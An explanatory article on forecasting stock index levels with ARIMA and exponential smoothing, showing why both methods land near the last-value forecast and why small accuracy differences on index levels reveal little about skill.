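# Forecasting stock index levels and returns with ARIMA and exponential smoothing: what accuracy comparisons can and cannot show

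## Index levels, returns and the last-value forecast

A stock index is a single number that tracks the combined value of a group of stocks. The S&P 500, for example, covers about 500 large US companies. Forecasters often try to predict an index from its past values alone, and two standard tools for this are ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models and exponential smoothing. Many studies fit both to the same index and rank them by forecast error. How much we can learn from such a ranking depends on how the index moves from day to day and how accurate a forecast made without a model would have been over the same days.

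### Index levels and returns

The combined market value of the S&P 500 companies runs to trillions of dollars, which is awkward to quote. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Index Mathematics Methodology* describes how the company divides this total by a scaling number, the divisor, to get the index level it publishes. The level is measured in index points. When one stock replaces another, the company adjusts the divisor so that the swap by itself does not move the index.

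A rise of 50 points is large for an index at 500 and modest for one at 5,000. Returns take out this difference of scale. If P(t) is the index level at the end of day t, the simple return is the change as a share of the starting level:

R(t) = (P(t) − P(t−1)) / P(t−1)

The log return is the change in the natural logarithm of the level:

r(t) = ln P(t) − ln P(t−1)

When an index rises from 5,000 to 5,050 points, the simple return is 50/5,000, or 1%, and the log return is ln(1.01), or 0.995%. The two are nearly the same for moves of this size. Researchers tend to prefer log returns because daily log returns add up to the log return for the whole period. If the index falls back to 5,000 the next day, the log returns are +0.995% and −0.995%, which sum to zero, while the simple returns are +1% and −0.990%, which sum to slightly more than zero. A log return can also be converted back to a level,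 since 5,000 × e^0.00995 gives 5,050. A forecast of tomorrow's return can therefore be turned into a forecast of tomorrow's level, or the reverse, if today's level is known.

The usual index series leaves out dividends. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *FAQ* on its dividend indices explains that the headline S&P 500 is a price return index, and that a separate total return version assumes investors reinvest their dividends. The omission hardly matters over a day, because a dividend yield of 1.5% a year is about 0.006% per trading day, but over decades it considerably lowers the average growth rate.

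### The random walk

In a random walk, each value equals the one before it plus a step that nobody can predict from the past:

P(t+1) = P(t) + ε(t+1)

The step ε has an average of zero, so the series is as likely to drift up as down over any stretch. If the steps have a constant non-zero average d, the series is a random walk with drift:

P(t+1) = P(t) + d + ε(t+1)

Each of these two equations gives a forecast for h periods ahead, where h is the horizon. For a random walk without drift, the forecast at every horizon is the latest value, P(t). This is the last-value forecast, also called the naive, persistence or no-change forecast. With drift, the forecast is P(t) + h × d, a straight line that starts from the latest value. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, stresses that the flat line without drift means a rise and a fall look equally likely, not that the forecaster expects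 the series to stand still.

A random walk fits a stock index better on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal percentage changes. Nau shows this with the monthly closing values of the S&P 500 from January 1950 to July 2009. Changes in points get larger as the index grows, while changes in the logarithm keep roughly the same spread throughout, with an average of 0.57% a month and a standard deviation of 4.2%. Nau finds no significant correlation between one month's change and earlier ones, and calls the series an almost perfect random walk.

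The drift in that series is real but very hard to estimate precisely. The average of some 714 monthly changes with a standard deviation of 4.2% has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points, so even sixty years of data are compatible with growth of roughly 3% to 11% a year. The drift matters more at longer horizons. It accumulates in proportion to the horizon h, whereas the standard deviation of the total move grows only with the square root of h, because the variances of independent steps add. On Nau's figures, the drift is about a seventh of the standard deviation at one month, nearly half of it at one year, and larger than it at ten years. Most comparisons of ARIMA with exponential smoothing use short horizons, where the drift matters little.

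### Why an index should come close to a random walk

Suppose traders could tell from past prices that an index now at 5,000 would stand at 5,050 tomorrow. They would buy its stocks today, pushing prices up until the remaining gap was too small to cover the cost of trading. Today's level would then already include the predictable part of tomorrow's move, and the rest would be the response to news that had not yet arrived. This is the core of the weak form of the efficient market hypothesis, which concerns past prices.

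The economist Paul Samuelson formalized the intuition as a theorem in 1965. *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (Samuelson, 2015, a reprint) shows, from a general model of price change, that the next period's price difference is uncorrelated with earlier ones. Samuelson then relaxes the assumption of zero expected gain to allow a constant average percentage gain, or drift. One would expect stocks to have some drift, since few people would hold something so risky for no reward.

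Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, observe that when many investors find a stable pattern and trade on it, their trades move prices and tend to remove the pattern. A model that did well on data from the 1990s may therefore have picked up a pattern specific to that decade. They also tie tests of efficiency to trading profits that someone could have made in real time. By that standard, a correlation between successive returns can persist in an efficient market if it is too weak to cover trading costs, because nobody can profit by trading on it. The efficiency argument therefore supports the claim that prices are close to a random walk, but how close has to be measured from data.

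A strict random walk requires independent steps that all come from the same distribution, so a calm month would not help predict whether the next month will be calm. Stock returns clearly fail this condition. Safari, Janisch and Lehéricy (2025), in *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years*, measured how strongly returns correlate with later returns, then did the same for absolute returns, which record the size of a move but not its sign. In traditional markets, the correlation between log returns quickly became indistinguishable from zero, while the correlation between absolute returns faded slowly. In their daily data, the fitted curve for absolute returns falls only to about a third when the gap between two days grows tenfold. Their data mix stock index futures with bonds, currencies and commodities, so this is evidence about financial prices in general more than about indices.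 For equities in particular, *The Bounce Has No Direction* (2026) also finds predictability in the magnitude of returns but not in their direction.

The size and direction of returns are somewhat related, though. Brou and Luger (2026), in *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns*, first model how large a monthly US market return will be and then the chance that it is positive, given its size. Their out-of-sample forecasts beat those of a linear regression by a substantial margin. That result needs a nonlinear model, whereas ARIMA and exponential smoothing are linear in their usual forms. For these two methods, predictable volatility changes how wide the forecast interval should be but not the point forecast.

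### Why the last value is the forecast to beat

For a random walk without drift, a few lines of algebra show that no method can improve on the last value. Let f be any forecast of tomorrow's level that someone could make today, from past levels and by any means. Tomorrow's level is P(t) + ε, so the forecast misses by (P(t) − f) + ε. Squaring this and taking the average over possible steps gives

expected squared error = (P(t) − f)² + 2(P(t) − f) × E[ε] + E[ε²]

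The average step E[ε] is zero whatever has happened before, so the middle term vanishes. The last term is the variance of the step, which no forecast can reduce. Only the first term depends on f, and it is zero when f equals P(t) and positive otherwise. The proof does not require all steps to have the same variance, so it also holds for a market with calm and volatile periods, as long as the average step remains zero given the past.

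Small departures from the last value change the typical forecast error very little. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Quantitative methods in finance*, a set of lecture notes, puts the average daily return of an index at about 0.05% and the standard deviation at about 1%. At a level of 5,000, that is a drift of 2.5 points a day and typical moves of 50. If there is no drift, the last-value forecast has an expected squared error of 2,500. A forecast 10 points away from the last value has an expected squared error of 2,600, which raises the typical error from 50 points to 51. If there is drift and the forecaster ignores it, the typical error rises from 50 to 50.06.

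The last-value forecast uses only the latest index level and needs no estimation, so it is the minimum benchmark for any index model. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) write in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that any model that beats it on a true random walk does so by pure chance, and that a large enough test should reveal this. They name stock market data among the series that come close to a random walk, and argue that a more complex model cannot be judged without this benchmark. A model with dozens of parameters that only matches the benchmark's accuracy is no more useful for forecasting tomorrow's level.

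Plotting a forecast alongside the index does not replace comparing its accuracy with that of the last-value forecast. If the last-value forecast updates every day, its graph is the index shifted one day to the right, so it appears to track the index closely. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that the eye picks up the short horizontal distance between the two lines, while the error is the vertical distance. They suggest plotting forecasts against outcomes as a scatter plot, without the time axis.

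### How forecasters measure the error

A fair test estimates a model's parameters on training data and judges its forecasts on test data, which come later in time and play no part in the estimation. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* explains that a model can fit the noise in its training data, so its errors there may understate its future errors. The same page adds that someone who tries many models and keeps the one with the smallest error on the test data can overfit those data too. A study that tries dozens of ARIMA specifications on one test period and reports the best has this problem.

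The forecast origin is the last date whose value the forecaster knows. In a fixed-origin evaluation, all forecasts start from one origin, usually the end of the training data. With 250 test days, that yields one forecast at each horizon from one to 250 days, and the measured accuracy depends on what the market did after that single date. In a rolling-origin evaluation, the forecaster makes a forecast, moves the origin forward, adds the new observation and forecasts again. The same 250 days then yield 250 one-day forecasts. Hewamalage and colleagues note that forecasters usually re-estimate ARIMA and exponential smoothing models at each new origin. They also caution that rolling makes it easier for future data to leak into training, for instance when someone smooths or rescales the whole series before splitting it.

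The forecast error e is the observed value minus the forecast. Suppose an index stands at 5,000 at the end of the training data and then closes at 5,050, 5,020 and 5,060. The last-value forecast gives different errors under the two designs:

| Day | Index level | Rolling-origin forecast | Error | Fixed-origin forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,050 | 5,000 | +50 | 5,000 | +50 |
| 2 | 5,020 | 5,050 | −30 | 5,000 | +20 |
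| 3 | 5,060 | 5,020 | +40 | 5,000 | +60 |

Three summaries of such errors appear in nearly every comparison. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root. For n forecasts,

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

With the rolling origin this is √[(2,500 + 900 + 1,600) / 3], or 40.8 points. The mean absolute error (MAE) averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them:

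MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

Here it is (50 + 30 + 40) / 3, or 40 points. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so the RMSE is never below the MAE, and one crash in the test period can dominate it. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the observed value y before averaging:

MAPE = (100 / n) × (|e₁/y₁| + |e₂/y₂| + … + |eₙ/yₙ|)

The three daily figures are 0.99%, 0.60% and 0.79%, and their average is 0.79%.

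With the fixed origin, the same rule on the same three days has an RMSE of 46.5 points, an MAE of 43.3 and a MAPE of 0.86%. The method is unchanged, but two of the forecasts look further ahead. The errors of an ARIMA model with a fixed origin and a rival with a rolling one are therefore not directly comparable, even if both cover the same dates.

MAE and MAPE can also move in opposite directions. One example on the Duke page uses a random walk with drift to forecast a made-up series of 100 values. The MAE rises from 0.76 in the training data to 0.84 in the 20 held-out values, while the MAPE falls from 3.86% to 2.26% because the values in the series grew proportionally more than the errors.

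Suppose a study compares two models properly, fitting both to the same training data and rolling the origin through the same test days. It reports a MAPE of 0.79% for model A and 0.81% for model B. What can we learn from model A's lower error on index levels?

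## What ARIMA and exponential smoothing predict for a stock index

How much an accuracy comparison can show depends partly on how much the two models' forecasts differ. The simplest form of exponential smoothing uses the same forecasting formula as one of the simplest ARIMA models, ARIMA(0,1,1). For an index that behaves like a random walk, either one usually gives a forecast within a few points of the last value.

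### Simple exponential smoothing

Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, traces the method to Robert Brown, a US Navy analyst who worked on tracking submarines in 1944. In the 1950s Brown applied the same idea to demand for spare parts, and Charles Holt independently developed a version for series with a trend.

The simple version keeps one running estimate of where the series stands. Textbooks call this estimate the level, but an index already has a published level, so "smoothed level" is clearer. Let P(t) be the index level at the end of day t and ℓ(t) the smoothed level. The method uses yesterday's smoothed level as its forecast for today. When the index closes, it measures the error and moves the smoothed level by a share α of that error:

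forecast for day t = ℓ(t−1)

e(t) = P(t) − ℓ(t−1)

ℓ(t) = ℓ(t−1) + α × e(t)

The share α is the smoothing parameter. Suppose an index closes at 5,000, 5,050 and 5,010 on three successive days, the smoothed level starts at 5,000, and α is 0.9:

| Day | Index level | Forecast | Error | Smoothed level after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 5,050 | 5,000 | +50 | 5,045 |
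| 3 | 5,010 | 5,045 | −35 | 5,013.5 |

The forecast for day 4 is 5,013.5, which is 3.5 points above the last value.

The method's name comes from the weights it puts on past values. The textbook section *Simple exponential smoothing* derives them by substituting each day's update into the next. In the example, the forecast is 0.9 × 5,010 + 0.09 × 5,050 + 0.009 × 5,000, plus 0.001 times the starting level, which again comes to 5,013.5. Each day's weight is a tenth of the one before. With a small α the weights fall slowly, so the forecast resembles an average over a long stretch of history. With α = 1 all the weight goes to the latest observation, so the forecast is the last value. Simple exponential smoothing covers the range between the average of all history and the last value, which Nau's *Notes on forecasting with moving averages* describes as the two extremes of forecasting a series from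 its own past.

The three steps above produce a point forecast but carry no assumption about how the data arise. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, a section of Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's online textbook, adds one. If the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the method becomes a full statistical model:

P(t) = ℓ(t−1) + ε(t)

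ℓ(t) = ℓ(t−1) + α × ε(t)

The textbook labels this model ETS(A,N,N), for additive errors, no trend and no seasonal pattern. The model gives forecast intervals and a likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under particular parameter values. Software can estimate α and the starting level by maximizing the likelihood. Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2008) point out in *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing* that this framework arrived decades after the methods themselves, with key papers in 1997 and 2002.

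A variant of the model makes the errors proportional to the smoothed level, which suits a growing index. With the same α and starting level, the two versions give the same point forecasts and differ only in their prediction intervals. Gardner adds that fitting them separately will almost never give the same α.

### ARIMA

Nau (2014), in *Introduction to ARIMA models*, traces ARIMA models to filtering methods that Norbert Wiener and other engineers developed in the 1930s and 1940s. The statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins turned them into a systematic procedure for business and economic data in the 1970s. Forecasters write a model with orders p, d and q as ARIMA(p,d,q).

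The order d is the number of times the forecaster differences the series, which means replacing each value with its change from the previous one. The rest of the model needs a stationary series, one whose average and spread do not change over time. Index levels are not stationary because they wander without returning to any fixed value, but their daily changes vary around a small constant. Differencing once is normally enough for an index, so d is normally 1. Nau explains that a series that needs differencing to become stationary is called "integrated."

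The orders p and q describe how today's change depends on the past. If y(t) is the change from day t−1 to day t, the model is

y(t) = c + φ₁y(t−1) + … + φₚy(t−p) + θ₁ε(t−1) + … + θ_qε(t−q) + ε(t)

The autoregressive terms, with weights φ, carry over part of the p most recent changes. The moving-average terms, with weights θ, carry over part of the q most recent errors. The constant c allows the average change to differ from zero, which gives the index a drift when d = 1. To forecast the index, we compute the expected changes and add them to its last observed value.

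If the index fell 40 points yesterday, an ARIMA(1,1,0) model with φ = 0.05 and no constant forecasts a fall of 2 points today. With p and q both zero and no constant, the model is ARIMA(0,1,0) and forecasts no change, which makes it the last-value forecast. Adding a constant makes it a random walk with drift.

Most software chooses the orders p, d and q with some version of a procedure by Hyndman and Khandakar, which the textbook section *ARIMA modelling in R* describes. The procedure first sets d with repeated KPSS tests. Each time a test rejects stationarity, the software differences the series and tests again. It then searches for the p and q that minimize an information criterion, moving step by step from a few initial models to their neighbours.

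An information criterion trades fit against the number of parameters. The best-known one, Akaike's, is

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

where L is the maximized likelihood and k the number of estimated parameters. Lower is better. AICc, the usual choice in automatic software, adds a further penalty that matters in short samples. With normally distributed errors and T observations, −2 ln L is T times the logarithm of the mean squared error, plus a constant. One more parameter therefore earns its place when it lowers that product by more than 2. For 1,000 days of data, this means cutting the RMSE on the training data by a little over 0.1%, for example from 50 points to just under 49.95.

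Information criteria such as AICc cannot be used to compare ARIMA with exponential smoothing because, as OTexts' *ARIMA vs ETS* explains, software computes the likelihood differently for the two classes. Forecasters need to compare errors on later data instead. In the section's example of quarterly cement production, the automatically chosen ARIMA model had the lower RMSE on the training data (0.100 against 0.102), but exponential smoothing had the lower RMSE on the test data (0.184 against 0.200).

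### The same formula with two names

The link between the two methods takes three lines of algebra. By the definition of the error, today's index level is yesterday's smoothed level plus today's error:

P(t) = ℓ(t−1) + e(t)

The update rule is ℓ(t) = ℓ(t−1) + α × e(t). Subtracting the first equation from the second and rearranging gives

ℓ(t) = P(t) + (α − 1) × e(t)

The forecast from simple exponential smoothing is therefore the last value plus (α − 1) times the latest error.

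An ARIMA(0,1,1) model without a constant has one moving-average term. Written for tomorrow's index level, it is

P(t+1) = P(t) + ε(t+1) + θ × ε(t)

Tomorrow's error averages zero, so the ARIMA(0,1,1) forecast is the last value plus θ times the latest error. It is identical to the exponential smoothing forecast if θ = α − 1 and both start from the same value. In the example above, α = 0.9, so θ = −0.1. The last value is 5,010 and the latest error is −35, so the ARIMA forecast is 5,010 + (−0.1) × (−35) = 5,013.5, the same as the smoothing forecast. If α = 1, θ is zero, ARIMA(0,1,1) reduces to ARIMA(0,1,0), and both methods forecast 5,010.

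The sign of θ may be reversed in software output. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* puts a minus sign in front of the moving-average term, so θ = 1 − α, as in Gardner's formula.

The other linear forms of exponential smoothing are also equivalent to ARIMA models with restricted parameters. According to OTexts, ARIMA is still not the more general class, because the nonlinear smoothing methods have no ARIMA counterpart. Many ARIMA models also have no equivalent smoothing method. *Conditions for the optimality of exponential smoothing forecast procedures* (1978) showed that Brown's smoothing procedures minimize the mean squared error only if the data come from a limited subclass of ARIMA processes.

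ARIMA(0,1,1) without a constant is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing, so if a study fits both to the same index and reports different errors, the difference must come from how the software estimated them, for instance from different starting values or limits on the parameters.

### Why fitting leads back to the last value

Suppose the index is a random walk without drift and a forecaster uses simple exponential smoothing with some fixed α. Tomorrow's index level is P(t) + ε(t+1), and the forecast is P(t) − (1 − α)e(t), so tomorrow's error is

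e(t+1) = ε(t+1) + (1 − α) × e(t)

Each error contains the day's unpredictable step plus a leftover share of the previous error. If σ² is the variance of the steps, the variance V of the errors must satisfy V = σ² + (1 − α)²V, which gives

V = σ² / (α(2 − α))

For α between 0 and 1, V is smallest at α = 1. For an index with typical daily moves of 50 points, the expected RMSE is:

| α | Expected RMSE (points) |
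|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.9 | 50.3 |
| 0.7 | 52.4 |
| 0.5 | 57.7 |
| 0.2 | 83.3 |

Software that fits α to the training data will therefore produce an estimate close to 1 if the sample is long, but rarely exactly 1, because chance patterns in the sample affect the estimate. For 1,000 days, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.03. An estimate of 0.97 moves the forecast away from the last value by 3% of the latest error, or 1.5 points after a 50-point error.

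A strong trend also pushes α towards 1, because a smoothed level that adjusts only partly will lag behind a rising series. A forum thread on the R software, *Simple exponential smoothing, how extract α and ^ ℓ 0?*, shows a fitted α of 0.9999 for Australian air passenger numbers, which rose for decades.

An α well below 1 is right for a different kind of series. In 1960 the economist John Muth studied data that consist of a random walk plus independent noise, such as a slowly changing demand that the forecaster observes with random error. As Gardner recounts, Muth found simple exponential smoothing to be optimal for such data. Later authors showed that the best α depends on the ratio of two variances. If q is the variance of the random walk's steps divided by the variance of the noise, then

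q = α² / (1 − α)

The optimal α is 0.9 when q is 8.1 and 0.5 when q is 0.5. The published closing level of a major stock index contains very little noise that disappears the next day, so q is large and α is close to 1. Advice from inventory forecasting therefore does not carry over. Gardner reports Johnston and Boylan's argument that α should not exceed 0.5, and objects that they did not try to reconcile this with the many series for which a higher value is optimal. On a random walk, capping α at 0.5 would raise the RMSE by at least 15%.

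Automatic ARIMA selection also tends to choose the random walk model, ARIMA(0,1,0), though less reliably. When the data follow a random walk, extra autoregressive or moving-average terms have nothing to capture, and the penalty in the information criterion favours leaving them out. But in a large sample, one unneeded parameter will by chance improve the fit enough to pass Akaike's criterion (AIC) about one time in six, and searching over many models makes a wrong choice more likely. The Bayesian criterion (BIC) is stricter, with a penalty per parameter of ln T instead of 2, where T is the number of observations. With 1,000 observations, an unneeded parameter passes it less than 1% of the time.

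Wrong selections of this kind change the forecast only slightly. With 1,000 days of data, a spurious moving-average term passes Akaike's criterion if its estimated weight exceeds about 0.045 in size. After a 50-point forecast error, a weight of about that size moves the next forecast by 2 or 3 points. A study may therefore report a complicated model whose forecasts are nearly the last value. Some software excludes the random walk model, (0,1,0), from its search. According to Minitab's *Methods for Forecast with Best ARIMA Model*, every candidate must include at least one autoregressive or moving-average term, so the search cannot return (0,1,0) even for a perfect random walk.

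Choosing the wrong model can measurably increase forecast errors. Gardner describes a simulation in which Hyndman generated data from an ARIMA(0,1,1) process and used Akaike's criterion to choose the model. The candidates all differenced the data once and had one moving-average term, one autoregressive term or one of each, with or without a constant. The chosen models had significantly larger squared errors than simple exponential smoothing, which already has the correct form for this process. By the same reasoning, the last-value forecast should be better than a selected model when the data are a random walk.

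Whether the model should include drift is less clear. For an index with an average daily return of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 1%, the average over 1,000 days is typically about 1.6 standard errors above zero, and Akaike's criterion favors including a constant once the average is more than about 1.4 standard errors from zero. The software is therefore almost as likely to leave drift out as to include it. It will probably include drift if the training period ends after several good years and omit it if the period ends after a crash.

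### Methods with a trend

Holt's method adds a second running estimate, the slope b(t), which is the expected change per day. In the notation of OTexts,

P(t) = ℓ(t−1) + b(t−1) + ε(t)

ℓ(t) = ℓ(t−1) + b(t−1) + α × ε(t)

b(t) = b(t−1) + β × ε(t)

A second parameter β sets how strongly each error changes the slope. The forecast for h days ahead is ℓ(t) + h × b(t). This method is equivalent to an ARIMA(0,2,2) model with θ₁ = α + β − 2 and θ₂ = 1 − α.

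If the data push α to 1, as they tend to for an index, the smoothed level is again the last value. The error is then the latest change minus the slope that the method expected, and the third equation becomes

b(t) = (1 − β) × b(t−1) + β × (P(t) − P(t−1))

With α = 1, Holt's method applies simple exponential smoothing to the daily changes, so it forecasts the last value plus an exponentially weighted average of past changes. For the three closing levels above, with β = 0.1 and a starting slope of zero, the 50-point rise lifts the slope to 5 points a day, and the 40-point fall lowers it to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−40) = 0.5. The forecast for day 4 is 5,010 + 0.5 = 5,010.5.

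The forecast's trend depends on β. At β = 0 the slope never changes, and the method is the random walk with drift. At β = 1 the slope is the latest change, so after a 40-point fall today the method forecasts another 40-point fall tomorrow. The textbook chapter *Exponential Smoothing* presents Holt's method as a compromise between a trend based on only the two latest values and one based on the whole history.

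When daily changes in the index are independent, any β above zero adds noise to the forecast. With typical daily moves of 50 points and β = 0.1, the slope estimate has a standard deviation of about 11.5 points a day. This raises the typical one-day error only from 50 points to 51.3, but the forecast multiplies the slope by the horizon. Twenty days ahead, the slope alone contributes a typical error of 229 points, about as much as the 224 points from unavoidable market movement, and the combined error is 320. Estimation on a long sample will therefore push β towards zero, but the criterion is normally based on one-day errors, which a slightly positive β increases only a little.

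The damped trend is a modification by Gardner and Eddie McKenzie that lets the slope fade. Each further day adds only a fraction φ of the previous day's increase, so the forecast for h days ahead is

ℓ(t) + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × b(t)

With φ between 0 and 1, the sum in brackets approaches φ/(1 − φ) and the forecast levels off. According to the textbook section *Estimation and model selection*, R restricts φ to between 0.8 and 0.98, so the total forecast rise is between 4 and 49 times the current daily slope. The equivalent model is ARIMA(1,1,2).

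Damping has worked well on other data. Gardner compared a damped trend with exponential smoothing models selected by Akaike's criterion for each of the 1,001 series in the M1 forecasting competition. At 18 periods ahead, the damped trend had an average percentage error of 21.7%, against 29.0% for the selected models. Many of those series had real but temporary growth. For a stock index, damping mainly limits the forecast error from a slope that was probably noise.

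### Flat, sloping and flattening forecasts

At a horizon of one day, all these methods land close together. Further out, they separate into a few shapes. Suppose the last value and the smoothed level are both 5,010 and the estimated slope, where there is one, is 2.5 points a day:

| Method | ARIMA equivalent | Shape | 1 day | 20 days | 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential smoothing | (0,1,1) | Flat | 5,010 | 5,010 | 5,010 |
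| Random walk with drift | (0,1,0) with constant | Sloping | 5,012.5 | 5,060 | 5,635 |
| Holt's method | (0,2,2) | Sloping | 5,012.5 | 5,060 | 5,635 |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.9 | (1,1,2) | Flattening | 5,012.3 | 5,029.8 | 5,032.5 |

Forecasts from an ARIMA model with d = 1 and no constant eventually become flat, whatever the model's other orders, because the forecast changes shrink to zero. In ARIMA(0,1,1), the latest error affects only the first forecast change, so the forecast is flat from the first step. The effect of autoregressive terms takes longer to fade, but for an index their coefficients are usually so small that the forecast is nearly flat within a few days. With a constant, the forecast settles into a steady slope.

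Ožbot, Škrjanc and Štruc (2025), in *A Neuro-Fuzzy System for Interpretable Long-Term Stock Market Forecasting*, forecast S&P 500 closing prices 30 or 60 time steps ahead from windows of the previous 60 or 150 steps, using data from 2001 to the start of 2023. Automatic selection chose an ARIMA(4,1,1) model. It generally forecast a constant value, except when a pronounced trend ran through the whole window, presumably because the autoregressive weights fitted to such a window make recent changes persist. The paper attributes the model's low RMSE to these flat forecasts, whose errors never became very large.

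The shape of the forecast has a large effect on measured accuracy in a fixed-origin test with a long horizon. If an index starts the test at 5,000 and rises steadily to 6,000 over 250 trading days, a flat forecast has an RMSE of about 580 points, while a forecast that climbs 2.5 points a day has one of about 217. If the index instead falls steadily to 4,500, the RMSE is about 290 for the flat forecast and 650 for the climbing one. Holt's method or ARIMA with drift would therefore look far better than simple smoothing in a study of the first period and far worse in a study of the second.

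Neither market would be unusual. With typical daily moves of 50 points, the standard deviation of a 250-day move is about 790 points. Even if the true drift is 2.5 points a day and the sloping forecast uses exactly that drift, the index ends the year closer to the flat line about one time in three. The more accurate forecast is often the one that happened to match the index's direction. A rolling origin with a one-day horizon largely removes this effect, because the drift then adds only 2.5 points to each forecast.

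Some methods compromise between flat and sloping forecasts. One is the Theta method, which did well in the later M3 competition. Its original description looks quite different from exponential smoothing, but Gardner cites a proof by Hyndman and Billah that it is simple exponential smoothing plus a drift equal to half the slope of a straight line through the data. Gardner also writes that nobody knows why half should be better than any other share.

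### The limit on α

In the cases so far, the two methods give almost the same one-day forecasts. They differ when index returns have positive autocorrelation, meaning that a rise tends to follow a rise. This can happen when some stocks in the index trade late.

In an ARIMA(0,1,1) model, the correlation between one day's change and the next is θ/(1 + θ²). Pollock derives this formula in *The IMA Model*, using the opposite sign convention for θ. Since θ = α − 1, the correlation is positive only if α is above 1. A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to θ of about 0.05 and α of about 1.05. Muth's random walk plus noise cannot produce a positive correlation, because noise that appears one day and vanishes the next makes successive changes negatively correlated.

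With α above 1, the smoothed level moves by more than the whole forecast error. For the three closing levels, α = 1.05 gives a day 4 forecast of 5,007.9, below the last value of 5,010, because the method extends the latest fall slightly. With α = 0.9, the forecast was above the last value because the method treats part of the fall as temporary.

Most software does not allow α above 1. SAS's *Smoothing Weights* describes the usual range of 0 to 1 as intuitive, since the new smoothed level is then an ordinary weighted average of the old level and the new observation. Hyndman, Akram and Archibald (2007), in *The admissible parameter space for exponential smoothing models*, call a model stable if the distant past has a negligible effect on the present estimate. In simple exponential smoothing, the influence of old data is multiplied by 1 − α each day, so it dies out whenever α lies between 0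 and 2. In the ARIMA version, the same condition is that θ lies between −1 and 1.

ARIMA software normally searches that whole range, while exponential smoothing software normally searches half of it. According to the documentation page *Exponential smoothing state space model*, the R package fable offers "usual" and "admissible" limits and imposes both by default, which keeps α below 1. If an index has a small positive autocorrelation, ARIMA(0,1,1) can fit θ = 0.05, while simple exponential smoothing stops at the upper limit for α and forecasts the last value. Gardner mentions a scheme by Pantazopoulos and Pappis for adjusting α automatically, which often produced values above 1. They reset these values to 1, which made the forecast equal to the last value each time.

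A damped trend partly gets around the ceiling. Gardner shows that with α = 1 it becomes an ARIMA(1,1,1) model, and with full weight on the trend as well, an ARIMA(1,1,0) model that carries over a share φ of the latest change. An autocorrelation of 0.05 that lasts one day would need φ = 0.05, far below R's minimum of 0.8. Within R's limits, a damped trend with φ = 0.8 and β = 0.06 gives successive changes a correlation of about 0.05, but the effect then fades by only a fifth each day. In the forecast, today's surprise therefore keeps pushing the index in the same direction for a week or more.

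## Why errors on index levels are small for any forecast close to the last value

One-day forecasts from ARIMA and exponential smoothing usually lie within a few points of the last value. If the index is a random walk without drift, this closeness alone nearly determines how accurate they will look.

### What the squared error consists of

Recall that for a driftless random walk, a forecast's expected squared error is the variance of the daily step plus the forecast's squared distance from the last value. Averaged over a test period, this becomes

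expected squared error = σ² + mean squared distance from the last value

where σ is the standard deviation of the daily step. With σ = 50 points and a typical distance of 5 points, the sum is 2,500 + 25, and the RMSE is 50.25 points. Larger distances cost more, but slowly at first:

| Typical distance from the last value (points) | Expected RMSE (points) | Excess over the last-value forecast |
|---|---|---|
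| 0 | 50.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 50.04 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 50.25 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 50.99 | 2.0% |
| 20 | 53.85 | 7.7% |
| 50 | 70.71 | 41.4% |

Forecasts from simple exponential smoothing with α = 0.9 differ from the last value by a tenth of the latest error, or about 5 points, which corresponds to the third row. Forecasts from an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with θ = −0.04 differ by about 2 points, which corresponds to the second. A study comparing the two would probably report that ARIMA was more accurate, with an error of 50.04 against 50.25. On a random walk, that ranking mostly reflects which model stayed closer to the last value.

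The identity holds on average, but chance affects the result of any single test. Each day's squared error also includes twice the product of the forecast's distance from the last value and the unpredictable step. This term averages zero in the long run, but for a forecast 5 points from the last value, its mean over 250 days will typically be about 30 squared points above or below zero. The distance itself adds only 25 squared points to the mean squared error. Such a forecast will therefore beat the last value in roughly one 250-day test out of five, even with no skill.

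*Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) proves the general case, in which the conditional mean, the average outcome given everything known at the time, replaces the last value. The mean squared error is then σ² plus the forecast's mean squared distance from the conditional mean, so no forecast that uses only the information available can have a mean squared error below σ².

### The 0.8 rule for percentage errors

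The last-value forecast misses by exactly the day's move, so its percentage error is almost the same as the size of that day's return. Its MAPE is therefore the average absolute return. Suppose returns are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, the daily volatility. Positive and negative returns contribute equally, so we can double the positive half:

average |r| = 2 × ∫₀^∞ r × e^(−r²/2s²) / (s√(2π)) dr

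The integral of r × e^(−r²/2s²) from zero to infinity is s², which leaves

average |r| = 2s / √(2π) = s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8s

The last-value forecast thus has a MAPE of about 0.8% for an index with a daily volatility of 1%. A study that defines accuracy as 100% minus the MAPE can therefore report about 99.2% accuracy without fitting a model.

*We don't quite know what we are talking about* (Decision Science News, 2007) recounts how Dan Goldstein and Nassim Taleb asked 87 people with training in finance for the daily and yearly standard deviations of a stock whose returns are normal and average 1% a day in absolute value. The average absolute value of such returns is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 1.25% a day, or 20% a year over 256 trading days. Someone who answers 1% a day has confused the average absolute move with the volatility. A reader who makes the same mistake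 will take a MAPE of 0.8% on an index with 1% daily volatility for a 20% improvement over repeating the last value, when repeating the last value would itself give a MAPE of about 0.8%.

Extreme days are more common in real returns than under a normal distribution. They raise the standard deviation more than the average absolute return, so the ratio for an actual index tends to be somewhat below 0.8. For a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common stand-in for daily returns, it is 0.71.

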